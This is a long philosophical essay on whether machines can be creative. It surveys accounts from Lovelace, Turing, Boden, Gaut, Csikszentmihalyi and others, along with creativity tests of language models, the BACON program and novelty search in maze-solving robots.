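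Their argument for that limit seems hasty. A language model gives some probability, however small, even to strange continuations. If a separate test can identify a good strange answer, the system can keep it and may then build on it. Only results can show whether this happens often enough to matter.

The product-first view is less suited to judging makers, such as the soap film that forms the shortest network. Pearson and colleagues object that people care about the process, at least when they call somebody creative, and would not call someone creative who knocked over some paint and happened to produce a beautiful picture. Amabile's rule may be good for judging a painting, but we can't use it to decide whether to expect another from the same source.

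### Neither intended nor accidental

The spilled paint example suggests that a creative product must be intended, since otherwise it would be a fluke. In the 2026 handbook chapter *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan says he thinks a product can be neither intended nor a fluke. When someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the strings sound good together. The harmony is not an accident, because somebody tuned the guitar, but the player need not have intended that particular sound.

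Langland-Hassan thinks that training tunes a neural network in much the same way. A network that learns to recognise pictures of goats starts with connections of random strength. A training procedure shows it pictures and adjusts the connections according to its successes and errors, until it can also recognise goats in new pictures. A second network can then learn to make goat pictures that fool the first. Each failure leads to an adjustment, and the two improve together. Nobody wrote down a rule for drawing a goat, and perhaps nobody could state the rule the network ends up with, but its pictures reliably look like goats.

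Human songwriters, on this account, are tuned by their genes and experience. Neil Young has described stopping work as soon as he starts thinking, and going on when an idea comes from nowhere. Paul Simon has said that he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. If we take them at their word, some excellent songs were neither planned nor lucky. (Both men did intend to write a song, which is a point the view's opponents can use.)

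Langland-Hassan draws too sharp a line between trained systems and older, programmed ones. He argues that if a machine follows a list of instructions, whoever wrote the list must have had all the interesting outputs in mind. That is true of a program that prints ten stored jokes, but not of AARON's colour schemes or of Deep Blue, whose engineers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Training makes it more obvious that the programmer did not supply the answer, but written rules can also have consequences that their author never worked out.

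Another worry is that a trained system only copies. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a compressed copy that has lost some detail. Langland-Hassan answers that such systems solve puzzles that weren't in their training data, and that a network stores statistical relationships between words, not texts it could cut and paste. The second point is too strong, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. The first point is better and can be checked case by case.

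He also admits that we are usually interested in what a work expresses about its maker, and that a system trained on nearly every picture on the internet may have no outlook of its own to express. This lack seems more serious in a poem than in a proof.

### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues think the tuning account is on the right track, but have two objections. The first is that "tuning" is too vague to separate a creative system from a lucky or repetitive one. A machine that made one good painting and broke down, or that kept making the same painting, could be expressing its tuning perfectly, but we wouldn't call it creative. The second is that Langland-Hassan doesn't explain why intentions seem so important to people, or why calling something creative sounds like praise. He attributes the praise to our habit of admiring artists. Pearson and colleagues find this too dismissive,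 since the word still sounds approving when people apply it to AI.

Their own proposal is that creativity is an *ability*. A system has it if its internal organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, by a process that is directed at a goal rather than random. The ability also has to be the main cause of the product, which it isn't when a skilled painter trips over a paint pot and makes a splash.

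Nobody can see an ability directly, so we infer it from evidence, and repeated success is among the best evidence. Proponents of this view argue that if a sealed black box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative without knowing what was inside. We also look for controlled unpredictability, between repetition and noise. Language models, whose choice of words is partly random, fit this description. Another sign is changing approach in response to obstacles, as a language model can when a user interrupts to complain that its story is dull.

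Intentions are evidence of the same sort. Someone who announces a plan, carries it out and can explain it afterwards was probably not just lucky. Knowing that engineers designed a system to produce new and valuable things helps too. None of these signs is necessary. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but we know that she planned it and worked through many difficulties, so we can be confident that she could have written another. People are more willing to call humans creative than machines or evolution because we usually know much more about how a human work came about. On this view, when we praise a machine, we may merely approve of its ability without thinking that it deserves credit.

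The account needs some adjusting for machines with fixed objectives. A program that proves the same theorem twice in the same way has done nothing new the second time, so its repeated successes have to be on different problems. The Logic Theorist's 38 theorems are evidence of an ability in a way that one would not be. Unpredictability matters less than Pearson and colleagues suggest. They want it because a system that only follows rules is likely to repeat itself, but a program with no randomness can produce a new proof whenever it gets a new theorem.

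They also argue that their account fits how people now talk. They counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in two collections of English text. Use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017 in Google's collection of books, and also rose recently in a collection of online newspapers and magazines. Both counts stop in 2022, so they miss nearly all the public discussion that followed ChatGPT's release in November of that year.

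Pearson and colleagues concede that this evidence is only suggestive. Some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative, or reporting the debate neutrally, and those who did mean to call AI creative may not have thought about it much. "Creative AI" can also mean software for creative work, just as an advertising agency's "creative department" is the department where its designers work. Pearson and colleagues also mention a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, in which people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise and fall together. This result fits the rival view that creativity needs an agent at least as well as it fits theirs.

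### What creativity tests measure

Measuring the ability would be better than counting words, and psychologists have tests for this. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) has a version for language models in which the object is a rope and each answer must be a phrase of one to five words. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as different in meaning from one another as possible. A computer scores the list by the average distance between the words in a model of word meanings.

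*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments comparing people and machines on such tests, and notes that people did better in some and machines in others. GPT-4 did better than 151 paid participants from an online panel in an experiment that used both of these tests and a task from a third, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. In 2026 Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, both outscored humans on the ten-noun task.

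Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, checked what a high score on that task means. They collected 500 answers from each model at each of up to three settings of randomness, and scored the first seven valid nouns in each answer. For comparison, they drew ten nouns at random from a large dictionary database 500 times. No family of models beat the random draws at any setting. Most families also scored higher when told to maximise their score on the test.

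Nakajima and colleagues then made the task harder by requiring each of the ten nouns to relate to a given cue word while still differing from the others. They used 539 cue words. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nouns such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns do badly on this task because they are unrelated to the cue. Smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced models gave answers that were closer to the cue and less varied. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training makes answers more appropriate but less novel, though they didn't test this.

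In a 2023 experiment by Erik Guzik and colleagues, GPT-4 took the verbal part of the Torrance tests eight times, and its best attempt equalled or beat the best of 24 students on fluency, flexibility and originality. Langland-Hassan argues that anyone who still denies that GPT-4 is creative must hold that the test is invalid, or that for some reason it is valid only for humans. The example of the random nouns illustrates one possible reason. People who try to list unrelated words have to resist the associations that come to mind, and those who do it well tend to do well on other creativity tests. A computer drawing words at random from a dictionary has no associations to resist, so a score that is good evidence of creativity in a person can be poor evidence of it in a machine.

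The tests are not very good evidence about people either. Gobet and Sala cite experiments in which scores on simple creativity tasks tracked general and verbal intelligence more closely than creative work in real life, though they note that other reviewers are more positive. The tests also fall short if creativity is finding new means to an end, because test-takers don't have to show that their ideas for using the rope would work. A proof or a winning game is better evidence because the idea behind it has to work.

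### Random generators

The ability account can easily rule out a lucky accident with spilled paint, because spilling the paint again would most likely make a mess. A random generator is harder to rule out, because it can run forever and will eventually produce something good. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a monkey at a typewriter that occasionally writes a good poem, and say that this isn't creativity.

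Suppose a monkey types at random on 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space. It would need on average 27²⁰ attempts, or about 4 × 10²⁸, to type a particular line of twenty characters. If a device locks each correct character in place, so that the monkey retypes only the wrong ones, the line takes about 96 rounds on average. The typing is still random, so all the improvement comes from using the result of each attempt to guide the next.

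But the locking device stores the line, so its builder already knew the answer. The test in a search for a proof doesn't contain the answer, so a random generator with such a test can find something its builder didn't know. If it does so regularly, the ability belongs to the generator and the test together. The *Illiac Suite* program was a modest example.

The musical dice games are a more awkward case for Pearson and colleagues because they show three of the signs of creative ability: they produce one new, presentable piece after another, the results are unpredictable within limits, and somebody designed them to do this. Yet few people would call a pair of dice creative. Pearson and colleagues could reasonably answer that the dice have no goal, or that the composer of the bars deserves the credit. Both answers also suggest that response to obstacles deserves more weight than the other signs,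 because a dice game carries on in the same way whatever happens. Responding to obstacles can't be enough by itself, however, since a thermostat responds to a cold room and never does anything new.

It also matters who rejects the bad attempts. If a user asks an image generator for a hundred pictures and keeps the best one, the user has supplied part of the ability, as Lenat did for EURISKO. A program that can check its own proofs can make thousands of failed attempts overnight and show its users only the one that worked. The fixed objective, which looked like a reason to deny that the machine was creative, lets it make this selection itself.

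## The view that creativity needs an agent with purposes of its own

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished calculating machine, could originate nothing but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She wanted to guard against exaggerated ideas of its abilities. People who doubt that machines can be creative still quote her.

Lovelace thought that the engine could tell people things they did not already know. She pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew the steps. One of her examples was a list of about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated them separately and agreed exactly on only 101, and the engine would eliminate such errors in calculation. She also imagined making up mathematical laws and having the engine work out numbers that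 nobody would otherwise have thought of calculating, though she saw this mostly as "philosophical amusement". Her objection was therefore about where ideas come from, since a person had to supply the method and a reason for wanting the new numbers.

The mathematician Alan Turing replied to her a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he considered two possible readings of her remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who can be certain that his own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that whoever knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

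Surprise is weak evidence of creativity, though. A program can surprise its author because of a typing error, and a roulette wheel surprises everybody.

Turing's reply about learning is better. He compared the sort of machine Lovelace described to a piano string, which sounds when the hammer hits it and then falls quiet. But in an atomic pile above a certain size, a single neutron from outside can start a reaction that keeps growing. Some minds turn one idea into many in this way, and Turing wondered whether a machine could too. He proposed building a program like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments, and he expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

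As Turing predicted, engineers who train a neural network often cannot say how it does what it does, so they did not, in Lovelace's sense, know how to order it to do so. But they did decide what to reward, so her objection still applies to the network's objective.

### Whose purposes are they?

The modern version of Lovelace's objection is that the purposes behind a machine's output belong to the people who design and use it. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, cites two people who hold this view. Elena Popa argues that AI systems can pursue goals but depend on humans to set them. Allison Parrish, a poet who writes programs that produce poetry, thinks it is always a mistake to credit the computer with a will of its own. She points out that nobody credits a Jackson Pollock painting to Pollock and a paint can, and she puts only her own name on her books.

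An obvious reply is that none of these people foresaw the output. In May 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got fourteen lines that she found funny but formally flawed. Engineers had built the program, other people had rated its answers during training, poets had written the sonnets it presumably learned from, and Brainard had thought a poem about cheese would be amusing. She concludes that none of them seems responsible for the sonnet, and she does not think ChatGPT is either, which leaves the poem without an author.

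So the reply only partly succeeds. If nobody foresaw the poem, people deserve less credit for it, but it doesn't follow that the machine deserves the rest. Lottery numbers are also unforeseen, and nobody gets credit for them.

People and machines might also share the credit. Elton (1993), in *Towards Artificial Creativity*, discusses a program by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird that improvised jazz bass lines by picking each note at random from those its fixed rules allowed. It would not notice or get bored if it played the same line twice. Johnson-Laird had done the judging in advance, when he wrote and revised the rules, so Elton thinks any creativity belongs to Johnson-Laird and the program together. On this reasoning, a program would deserve more of the credit if it did its own judging and its standards changed as it went along, as AM's, a program by Lenat, did to some extent.

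### The argument from praise

Why should it matter to creativity whose purposes they are? Some philosophers answer with the *agency condition*, the claim that only what an agent produces can be creative, and on most versions only what it produces intentionally. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, defend it with an argument about praise, which we can set out in steps:

1. Calling something creative is a way of praising it.
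2. This kind of praise is appropriate only if somebody is responsible for the thing.
3. Only an agent can be responsible for a thing in this way, and only if the agent did not make it by accident.
4. So only what an agent makes, and does not make by accident, can be creative.

Applying this to machines takes a further premise, that they are not agents of the right kind.

The philosopher Berys Gaut supports the condition with the example of spilled paint, where even a beautiful result is pure luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pattern that looks pleasing from high above. The snowboarder is an agent but did not mean to make a pattern, so the pattern is not creative.

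Paul and Stokes also appeal to how people talk. "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense, and so does "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it". Someone who believes that God makes sunsets could say the first sentence seriously, which fits the idea that "creative" implies a maker. People asked why a Pollock painting is creative will probably describe how he dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor.

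Finally, Paul and Stokes imagine two worlds with objects like our artworks and tools. In one, the objects simply appear whenever somebody needs them. In the other, the inhabitants produce them by instinct, as easily as we breathe. Paul and Stokes think neither world contains any creativity. They admit that none of their arguments is conclusive alone, but think the arguments together make a strong case.

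The second step is the weakest. People praise a singer's natural voice or a racehorse's speed without holding the singer or the horse responsible for it. Pearson and colleagues relied on the same point when they separated approving of an ability from giving credit for it. The odd sentences show how people talk about familiar cases, and until recently nearly everything called creative had a human maker. As for Pollock, someone could likewise defend calling a machine's proof creative by describing how the program found it, so the Pollock argument supports a condition on the process better than one on agency.

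The inhabitants of the world of instinct not only lack intentions but also never try something, see it fail and try something else. If they did, even without forming intentions, it would be much less obvious that they were not creative, and they would be much more like a program that searches.

### Judgment and flair

An agent with a purpose may still not be creative. Elton imagines a historian discovering that Bach was tone-deaf. This Bach ran experiments on listeners, worked out a theory of good music, and composed by following the theory and rolling dice to decide whatever it left open. He intended to produce good music and deserves credit as a psychologist, but Elton denies that he was musically creative, because he never judged any music himself.

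Some artists have left almost everything except the judging to chance. The Dadaist Hans Arp tore up a drawing he was unhappy with, later noticed that the scraps on the floor had formed a striking pattern, and pasted them down that way. His contribution was seeing that the pattern was good.

Gaut includes judgment in a requirement he calls *flair*. Each of its four parts excludes a kind of process he considers uncreative. In *Can AI Create with flair?*, Helliwell argues that a machine could meet all four, with one change to the second.

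| What flair requires | What Gaut wants to exclude | How a machine could meet it, according to Helliwell |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | Paint that lands on a canvas by accident | Training shapes the output, so it is not pure luck |
| Some understanding or skill | Mechanically trying every combination | The machine learns and practises making images |
| Judgment in applying rules | Painting by numbers | The machine forms its own rules during training |
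| An ability to evaluate the work | A chimpanzee that paints until a trainer takes the picture away | One network scores the pictures of another |

Gaut once called Deep Blue's search "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess". In 2010 he argued that computers cannot be creative if, as the philosopher John Searle maintained, they cannot understand anything. Helliwell points out that many philosophers reject Searle's view, and that Gaut sometimes requires only understanding *or* skill. Gaut describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everyone has and that one can learn and practise, and image generators arguably have one. Helliwell adds that skill does not require understanding, since great athletes do not always make great coaches.

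The coaching example only partly supports Helliwell's argument, because a tennis player who cannot explain her serve can usually still tell a good serve from a bad one, which is a kind of understanding. The fourth part of flair is also harder for image generators to meet than the table suggests. Helliwell has in mind paired networks like the two that learned to make goat pictures. In these pairs, the scoring network rewards resemblance to existing pictures, and engineers normally use it only during training. A program that checks its own proofs can more plausibly be said to evaluate its work.

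Helliwell thinks that AI systems act purposively but have no intentions, and so are not agents. Helliwell concedes that creativity may require agency as well as flair, in which case flair alone would not make these systems creative. Currie and Turner, whose work Helliwell draws on, reject the agency requirement. They argue that evolution has a kind of flair, because it explores, combines and responds to circumstances, and that it can be creative without deserving praise.

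### Curiosity, acceptance and authenticity

Brainard thinks that creativity also requires curiosity. She imagines two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a detailed plan from a library book, while the other starts with a vague idea and tries things out. Brainard counts only the second as creative, citing Gaut's principle that a creative person cannot know in advance exactly what she will make and exactly how. Creating is therefore partly finding out, and a creative agent must be motivated partly by wanting to find out. Brainard grants that ChatGPT learned a great deal in training, but she argues that it does not care whether it learns anything and pursues nothing unless somebody tells it to.

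Some of her evidence is weak or out of date. When she gave ChatGPT a chance to show curiosity, it answered that it had no preferences, but companies train chatbots how to answer such questions. She also cited a finding that GPT-4 could not store steps of reasoning or review its answers unprompted, but later models can do both. Her main point, that nothing matters to the program, does not depend on this evidence.

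In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019), the philosopher Sean Kelly adds the condition that a new idea counts as creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good. A concert that Arnold Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot, but other musicians later took up his techniques, and he changed what people understood music to be. Kelly grants that a program could rewrite its own rules and produce music just as strange. But he denies that we could hear it as a vision of how the world should be, as people came to hear Schoenberg's, if we knew an algorithm had produced it.

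Kelly calls Go, which has a fixed objective, a "toy domain" because a strategy in Go is good if and only if it wins. He thinks the deepest creativity changes what people count as good, which nobody can do by playing Go well. He allows that mathematicians might call a machine creative if it settled an important open problem with a clever proof, but he would still rank the machine well below Schoenberg.

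Kelly's view excludes machines through its claim about vision, which is a claim about the maker. The requirement of acceptance does not exclude them, since a community could accept a machine's work. That requirement also gives odd results for people. If Schoenberg's scores had all burned before anybody accepted them, he would still have composed them in the same way, and it would be strange to conclude that he had not been creative.

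In *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"*, the psychologist Mark Runco (2025) argues that the standard definition of creativity is too loose because AI can meet it by producing things that are original and effective. He adds two requirements, authenticity (honest self-expression) and intentionality (deliberate choice), and calls what machines do "artificial creativity". His reasons are partly practical, since a teacher who grades only the product will prefer a chatbot's polished essay to a rougher one that a student thought out alone, even though the student's involved more creativity.

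That is a good reason for teachers and psychologists to care about how people create. It is a weaker reason to think that machines cannot create, because anyone who tightens a definition after machines have met it has assumed that they should fail. It is also unclear what would count as honest self-expression in a proof.

### Must a creator love the work?

According to Runco, human creators are also intrinsically motivated, meaning they do the work for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute over whether creativity requires such motivation. In a 1973 experiment, children drew less creative pictures with magic markers when offered a prize. From this and similar studies, Teresa Amabile concluded in 1983 that intrinsic motivation helps creativity and outside rewards hurt it. Later studies found that rewards made people more creative if experimenters first got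 them to think about the pleasure of the activity. In 1996 Amabile revised her view, arguing that rewards harm creativity when they control people but can help when they inform or enable them.

Matthew Kieran uses this research to argue that creativity at its best is a virtue, like generosity. He accepts that people can make new and valuable things for money or fame, and calls this minimal creativity. He thinks exemplary creativity requires valuing creativity for itself.

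Gaut replies with counterexamples. In one experiment, psychology students thought of more creative titles for short stories when they stood to earn money, even though nobody had primed them to think about the pleasure of the task. James Watson and Francis Crick wanted to beat Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA. Picasso and Matisse spurred each other on. Paul MacCready built a prize-winning human-powered aircraft in 1977 because he needed the money to pay his debts. One historian argues that the Poles broke the German Enigma cipher before the French did because they were more afraid of a German invasion.

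Gaut also notes that Amabile's principle is about what tends to help creativity. Someone who gives to charity only to look good is not really generous, but someone who paints superbly only to become famous is still creative. Kieran can answer that he was talking about exemplary creativity. But even minimal generosity requires the right motive, so Gaut thinks Kieran would then have to give up the comparison between creativity and virtue.

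Gaut has the stronger argument, at least on whether love of the work is necessary. A single creative act done purely for money would show that it isn't, whatever happens on average. His examples also raise a problem for Brainard. The Polish codebreakers badly wanted to know how Enigma worked, but perhaps only because their country's survival depended on it. If that counts as curiosity, then wanting to know something as a means to an end is enough for curiosity, and a program that seeks out the information it needs for a task does something at least similar. If it doesn't count, Brainard has to doubt whether the codebreakers were creative.

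### Having a goal, choosing it and caring about it

People who say a creator needs purposes of its own may mean that it must have a goal, that it must have chosen the goal, or that it must care about it. MacCready had a goal and chose to pursue it, but somebody else had written the rules of the prize, and he seems to have cared more about his debts than about flying. A codebreaker under orders has a goal and may care about it desperately without having chosen it.

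Suppose a user tells an AI agent to make a slow program run twice as fast without failing any of its tests. The agent reads the code, makes a change and runs the tests. If they fail, it undoes the change and tries another approach, and it stops when the program is fast enough. The agent has a goal in the sense that separates it from a falling pot of paint, because the goal explains what it does at each step and the result is no accident. (Whether it has a goal in the sense of a mental state is a further question.)

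We have much less reason to think that the agent cares. Brainard allows that ChatGPT adopts an end, in a sense, when it carries out a request, but denies that the end matters to it. The agent's persistence is poor evidence that it cares, because a company trained it to persist. Nothing obviously bad happens to the agent if it fails, whereas MacCready would have stayed in debt. Gaut's counterexamples show that people need not love the work, but everyone in them cared about something, such as money, a rival or staying alive. A critic could therefore drop the requirement of intrinsic motivation and still insist that a creator must have something at stake.

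Brainard takes a reason for this requirement from the philosopher Gary Watson, who holds that what we do on our own account shows what we stand for. ChatGPT's sonnet praises cheese, but nobody should conclude from it that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. Similarly, the philosopher Susan Wolf, whom Brainard also cites, thinks that if an eye defect had kept El Greco from seeing in his elongated figures what we see, it would be a mistake to judge him by what we see.

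This reason is strong when we read a poem to learn how somebody sees the world, but weak when we want a faster program, which runs just as fast whatever its maker values. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* argues that successful creators stand out because they notice new possibilities that suit their aim and act on them, as when a painter sees that a few more strokes would make a smile enigmatic. They need not try harder or have better values than other people. An agent that finds an unusual way to speed up the program has done something comparable, at least in its effects.

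The agent does not choose its main task, so it clearly fails the demand for choice there. It can set itself smaller tasks, such as rewriting one slow routine, and it may refuse some requests, though its training largely determines which. But being assigned the main task need not count against the agent's method. If a codebreaker under orders finds a new way into a cipher, the method is hers, and the officer who gave the order can take credit only for picking the right cipher.

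## The view that creativity lies in choosing and changing the problem

Choosing which cipher to break may take creativity, and some psychologists think it takes more creativity than breaking it. They use the term *problem finding* for choosing or formulating a problem, as opposed to solving one supplied by somebody else. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". If they were right, the most creative part of the work is often done before a machine with a fixed objective starts.

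The psychologist Jacob Getzels placed problems on a scale from presented to discovered. In a presented problem, such as a sum in a school textbook, the question, the method and the form of a correct answer are all known. In a discovered problem, somebody has to notice that there is a problem, then find a method and decide what would count as a solution.

### Thirty-one still lifes

In the 1960s Getzels and a doctoral student tested the idea at an art school in Chicago. Their 1971 paper, which opens Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014), describes 31 male students who came one at a time to a studio with two tables. On one table lay 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a gear shift. Each student arranged whatever he liked on the empty table and drew it until he was satisfied. An observer took notes and photographs, and recorded three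 things before the drawing began:

- how many objects the student handled
- how unusual his choices were, compared with those of the other students
- how closely he explored the objects, for instance by looking through a lens or folding the hat into new shapes.

Three more measures covered the drawing itself: how late its final structure appeared in the photographs, whether the student changed his materials or rearranged the objects, and how far he departed from what was in front of him. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall value, without knowing who had made them.

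Students who explored more before they started drawing made drawings that the judges found more original, but not clearly better drawn. The combined score for the stage before drawing correlated at 0.54 with originality and 0.28 with craftsmanship, and the weaker correlation could be chance in a group this small.

The judges did not agree closely, and one of them equated originality with honesty and naivety. Csikszentmihalyi illustrates the result by saying that experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their beginnings to ones recognisable from the first strokes, but the 1971 figures hardly support this. The closest measure, how late the final structure appeared, had a correlation of only 0.08 with originality and 0.09 with overall value.

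The study is famous partly for its follow-up. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* reports that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. Those who had done more problem finding had been more successful by measures such as gallery shows and sales. Of the 11 who had done the least, eight had given up art.

After 18 years the link between talent and careers looked weaker. Csikszentmihalyi found some of the most promising former students teaching, working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a successful plumbing contractor. Women at the school had done better than men on creativity tests and in their teachers' opinion, yet none of them was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. He concluded that success also depends on the critics, dealers and curators who decide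 what to accept. If so, a career is an unreliable measure of how creative someone was at art school.

The assignment matters more to the question about machines than the students' careers do. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi told the students to draw a still life and supplied the objects and materials, so the students found problems within someone else's task by making a vague request specific. The experiment is some evidence that exploring a task before settling on an approach goes with originality, but it does not show that a creator has to choose the task.

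### BACON and Kepler's third law

The program at the centre of the dispute over machines was BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, which looked for formulas in tables of measurements. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes an early version that used a few simple rules to detect constant values and trends. In outline, the rules that matter here are:

1. If a quantity is the same in every row, report it as a law.
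2. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other and add the result as a new column.
3. If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them and add the result as a new column.

In this example, the program receives the distances of four planets from the sun (D, with the earth's distance as 1) and the times they take to orbit it (P, in years). The program computes the last three columns itself.

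| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law: the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun.

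In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) took such results as evidence that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving and needs no theory of its own. An experiment with people gives him some support. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received data equivalent to Kepler's without knowing what the numbers stood for. Four found the law, a fifth came very close, and their methods were similar to BACON's.

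In 1988 Simon and Csikszentmihalyi argued about BACON in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology*. Csikszentmihalyi objected that the program found regularities only because its programmers had chosen data they knew contained them and had given it the means to describe them. He wrote that a reasonably bright high-school student could do as much with the same help, and nobody would call the student creative. Kepler had no such help when he found his third law in 1618, after looking for a connection between the planets' distances and periods since the 1590s.

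Simon replied that Csikszentmihalyi was "glorifying unreason". He agreed that motivation and attention matter, but thought that scientists find problems the same way they solve them. One of his examples was Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how the body makes urea. Krebs had a new academic post and needed a research programme, so designing one was the problem he had to solve. Csikszentmihalyi answered that, if this were enough, every academic coming up for tenure would find and solve a creative problem. He wanted a program that could pick a workable problem from a set of vague concerns, develop its own methods and refuse a problem it was given. He expected programs might eventually do this.

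Csikszentmihalyi was right that BACON started late. Choosing those two columns was a large part of the discovery, since most facts about planets are not connected by a simple formula. His example of the high-school student is less convincing. Ten of the 14 people in the experiment failed to find the law, and a student who did find it would have had an idea that was new to them, even if Kepler had it first. The demand that a program be able to refuse a problem seems to be about independence rather than creativity, since a codebreaker under orders may not be able to refuse either.

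Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* separately assesses the descriptive and constructive power claimed for BACON's method. Csikszentmihalyi's objection mainly weakens the claim that the method describes discovery, since a program can be a poor model of Kepler and still be good at finding laws.

### Rules, search and evaluation

To say that a system changes the problem could mean several things. In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins separated them in a formal version of Boden's theory of conceptual spaces. He starts with U, the set of everything that anybody could conceivably propose, and adds three components:

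- R, the rules, which determine the members of U that belong to the conceptual space
- T, the search strategy, which takes the candidates found so far and produces the next ones
- E, the evaluation, which says how valuable a candidate is.

The conceptual space is then C = {x in U : R accepts x}. The valuable candidates may not be in C, and even if they are, T may not be able to reach them. If C contains nothing good enough, a better search within C won't help, and the rules have to change. T can also produce something outside C that scores highly under E, which is another reason to change the rules.

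The puzzle of joining the four corners of a unit square shows what each change does. At first, lines may run only between corners, so the program lists the sixteen loop-free networks and picks the shortest.

| Change | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R | Lines may also meet at added junctions | The best length falls from 3 to 2.732 |
| T | Keep adding the shortest link that joins separate pieces | The best length is still 3, with less work |
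| E | The network must also stay connected if any one line breaks | The best network is all four sides, with length 4 |

Under the new evaluation, networks with loops no longer waste line, so a program that had discarded them would have to bring them back.

By Boden's definition, a system that changes R and T but never E has still transformed the space, because it has made something impossible possible. Kekulé did much the same with the benzene ring, which chemists could still judge by whether it fitted what they knew about benzene. If a transformation had to include a change of E, Boden would lose one of her best examples. Schoenberg, at least as Sean Kelly describes him, changed what people counted as good music. A system with a fixed objective could not do that, though it could still make a transformation like Kekulé's.

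A system that could change E would also need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. When it tries new rules, it can keep those that lead to higher scores under the old evaluation. When it changes the evaluation, the old scores are no longer a neutral test. It then needs a further standard, which somebody has to supply, or it changes its values at random. People have the same difficulty, and they often leave it to argument, fashion or later generations.

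### Rewarding novelty in a maze

Even when the objective is right, closeness to it can be a bad guide to reaching it. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley argues that ambitious objectives are deceptive, because the stepping stones towards them often look nothing like them. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) gives the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site.

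Joel Lehman and Stanley put this to the test in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), with simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A small neural network steered each robot. An evolutionary program ran the robots, scored them, and made slightly altered copies of the networks with the best scores. One version scored a robot by how close it ended to the goal. The other ignored the goal and scored novelty, which was the average distance between the place where the robot ended and the nearest places where others had ended:

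novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances to the k nearest end points among those of the current robots and a stored collection of earlier ones.

In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends lay close to the goal, and the correct route first led away from it. Rewarding closeness to the goal produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, while rewarding novelty did so in 39. Both methods worked in the easier maze, but rewarding novelty took about a third as many trials.

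Robots rewarded for closeness got stuck in the dead ends, because any small change that took them out lowered their score. Robots rewarded for novelty went into the dead ends too, but once enough of them had been there, another visit brought very little reward. They had to get better at steering round walls to reach somewhere new.

The walls also limited how many new places the robots could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, robots could keep scoring as novel by wandering off into empty space. Both methods then rarely succeeded, and novelty search had no clear advantage.

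Novelty search also depends on what counts as a difference in behaviour. The experimenters compared where the robots ended up, which is what matters in a maze. If they had rewarded new ways of wobbling, they would probably have got robots that wobbled in many ways without making useful progress through the maze. The test was also rather unfair to the search that rewarded closeness to the goal, because the program measured distance in a straight line through the walls. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better guide, but measuring it would have required knowing the way through the maze.

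Another risk is that a search for novelty produces mostly noise. Budd and Scarfe quote a 2024 definition of open-endedness, from a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind, that excludes noise. An open-ended system must keep producing things an observer could not predict, but the observer must get better at predicting them after seeing more of the earlier ones. Random noise never becomes more predictable, so a system that produces only noise is not open-ended.

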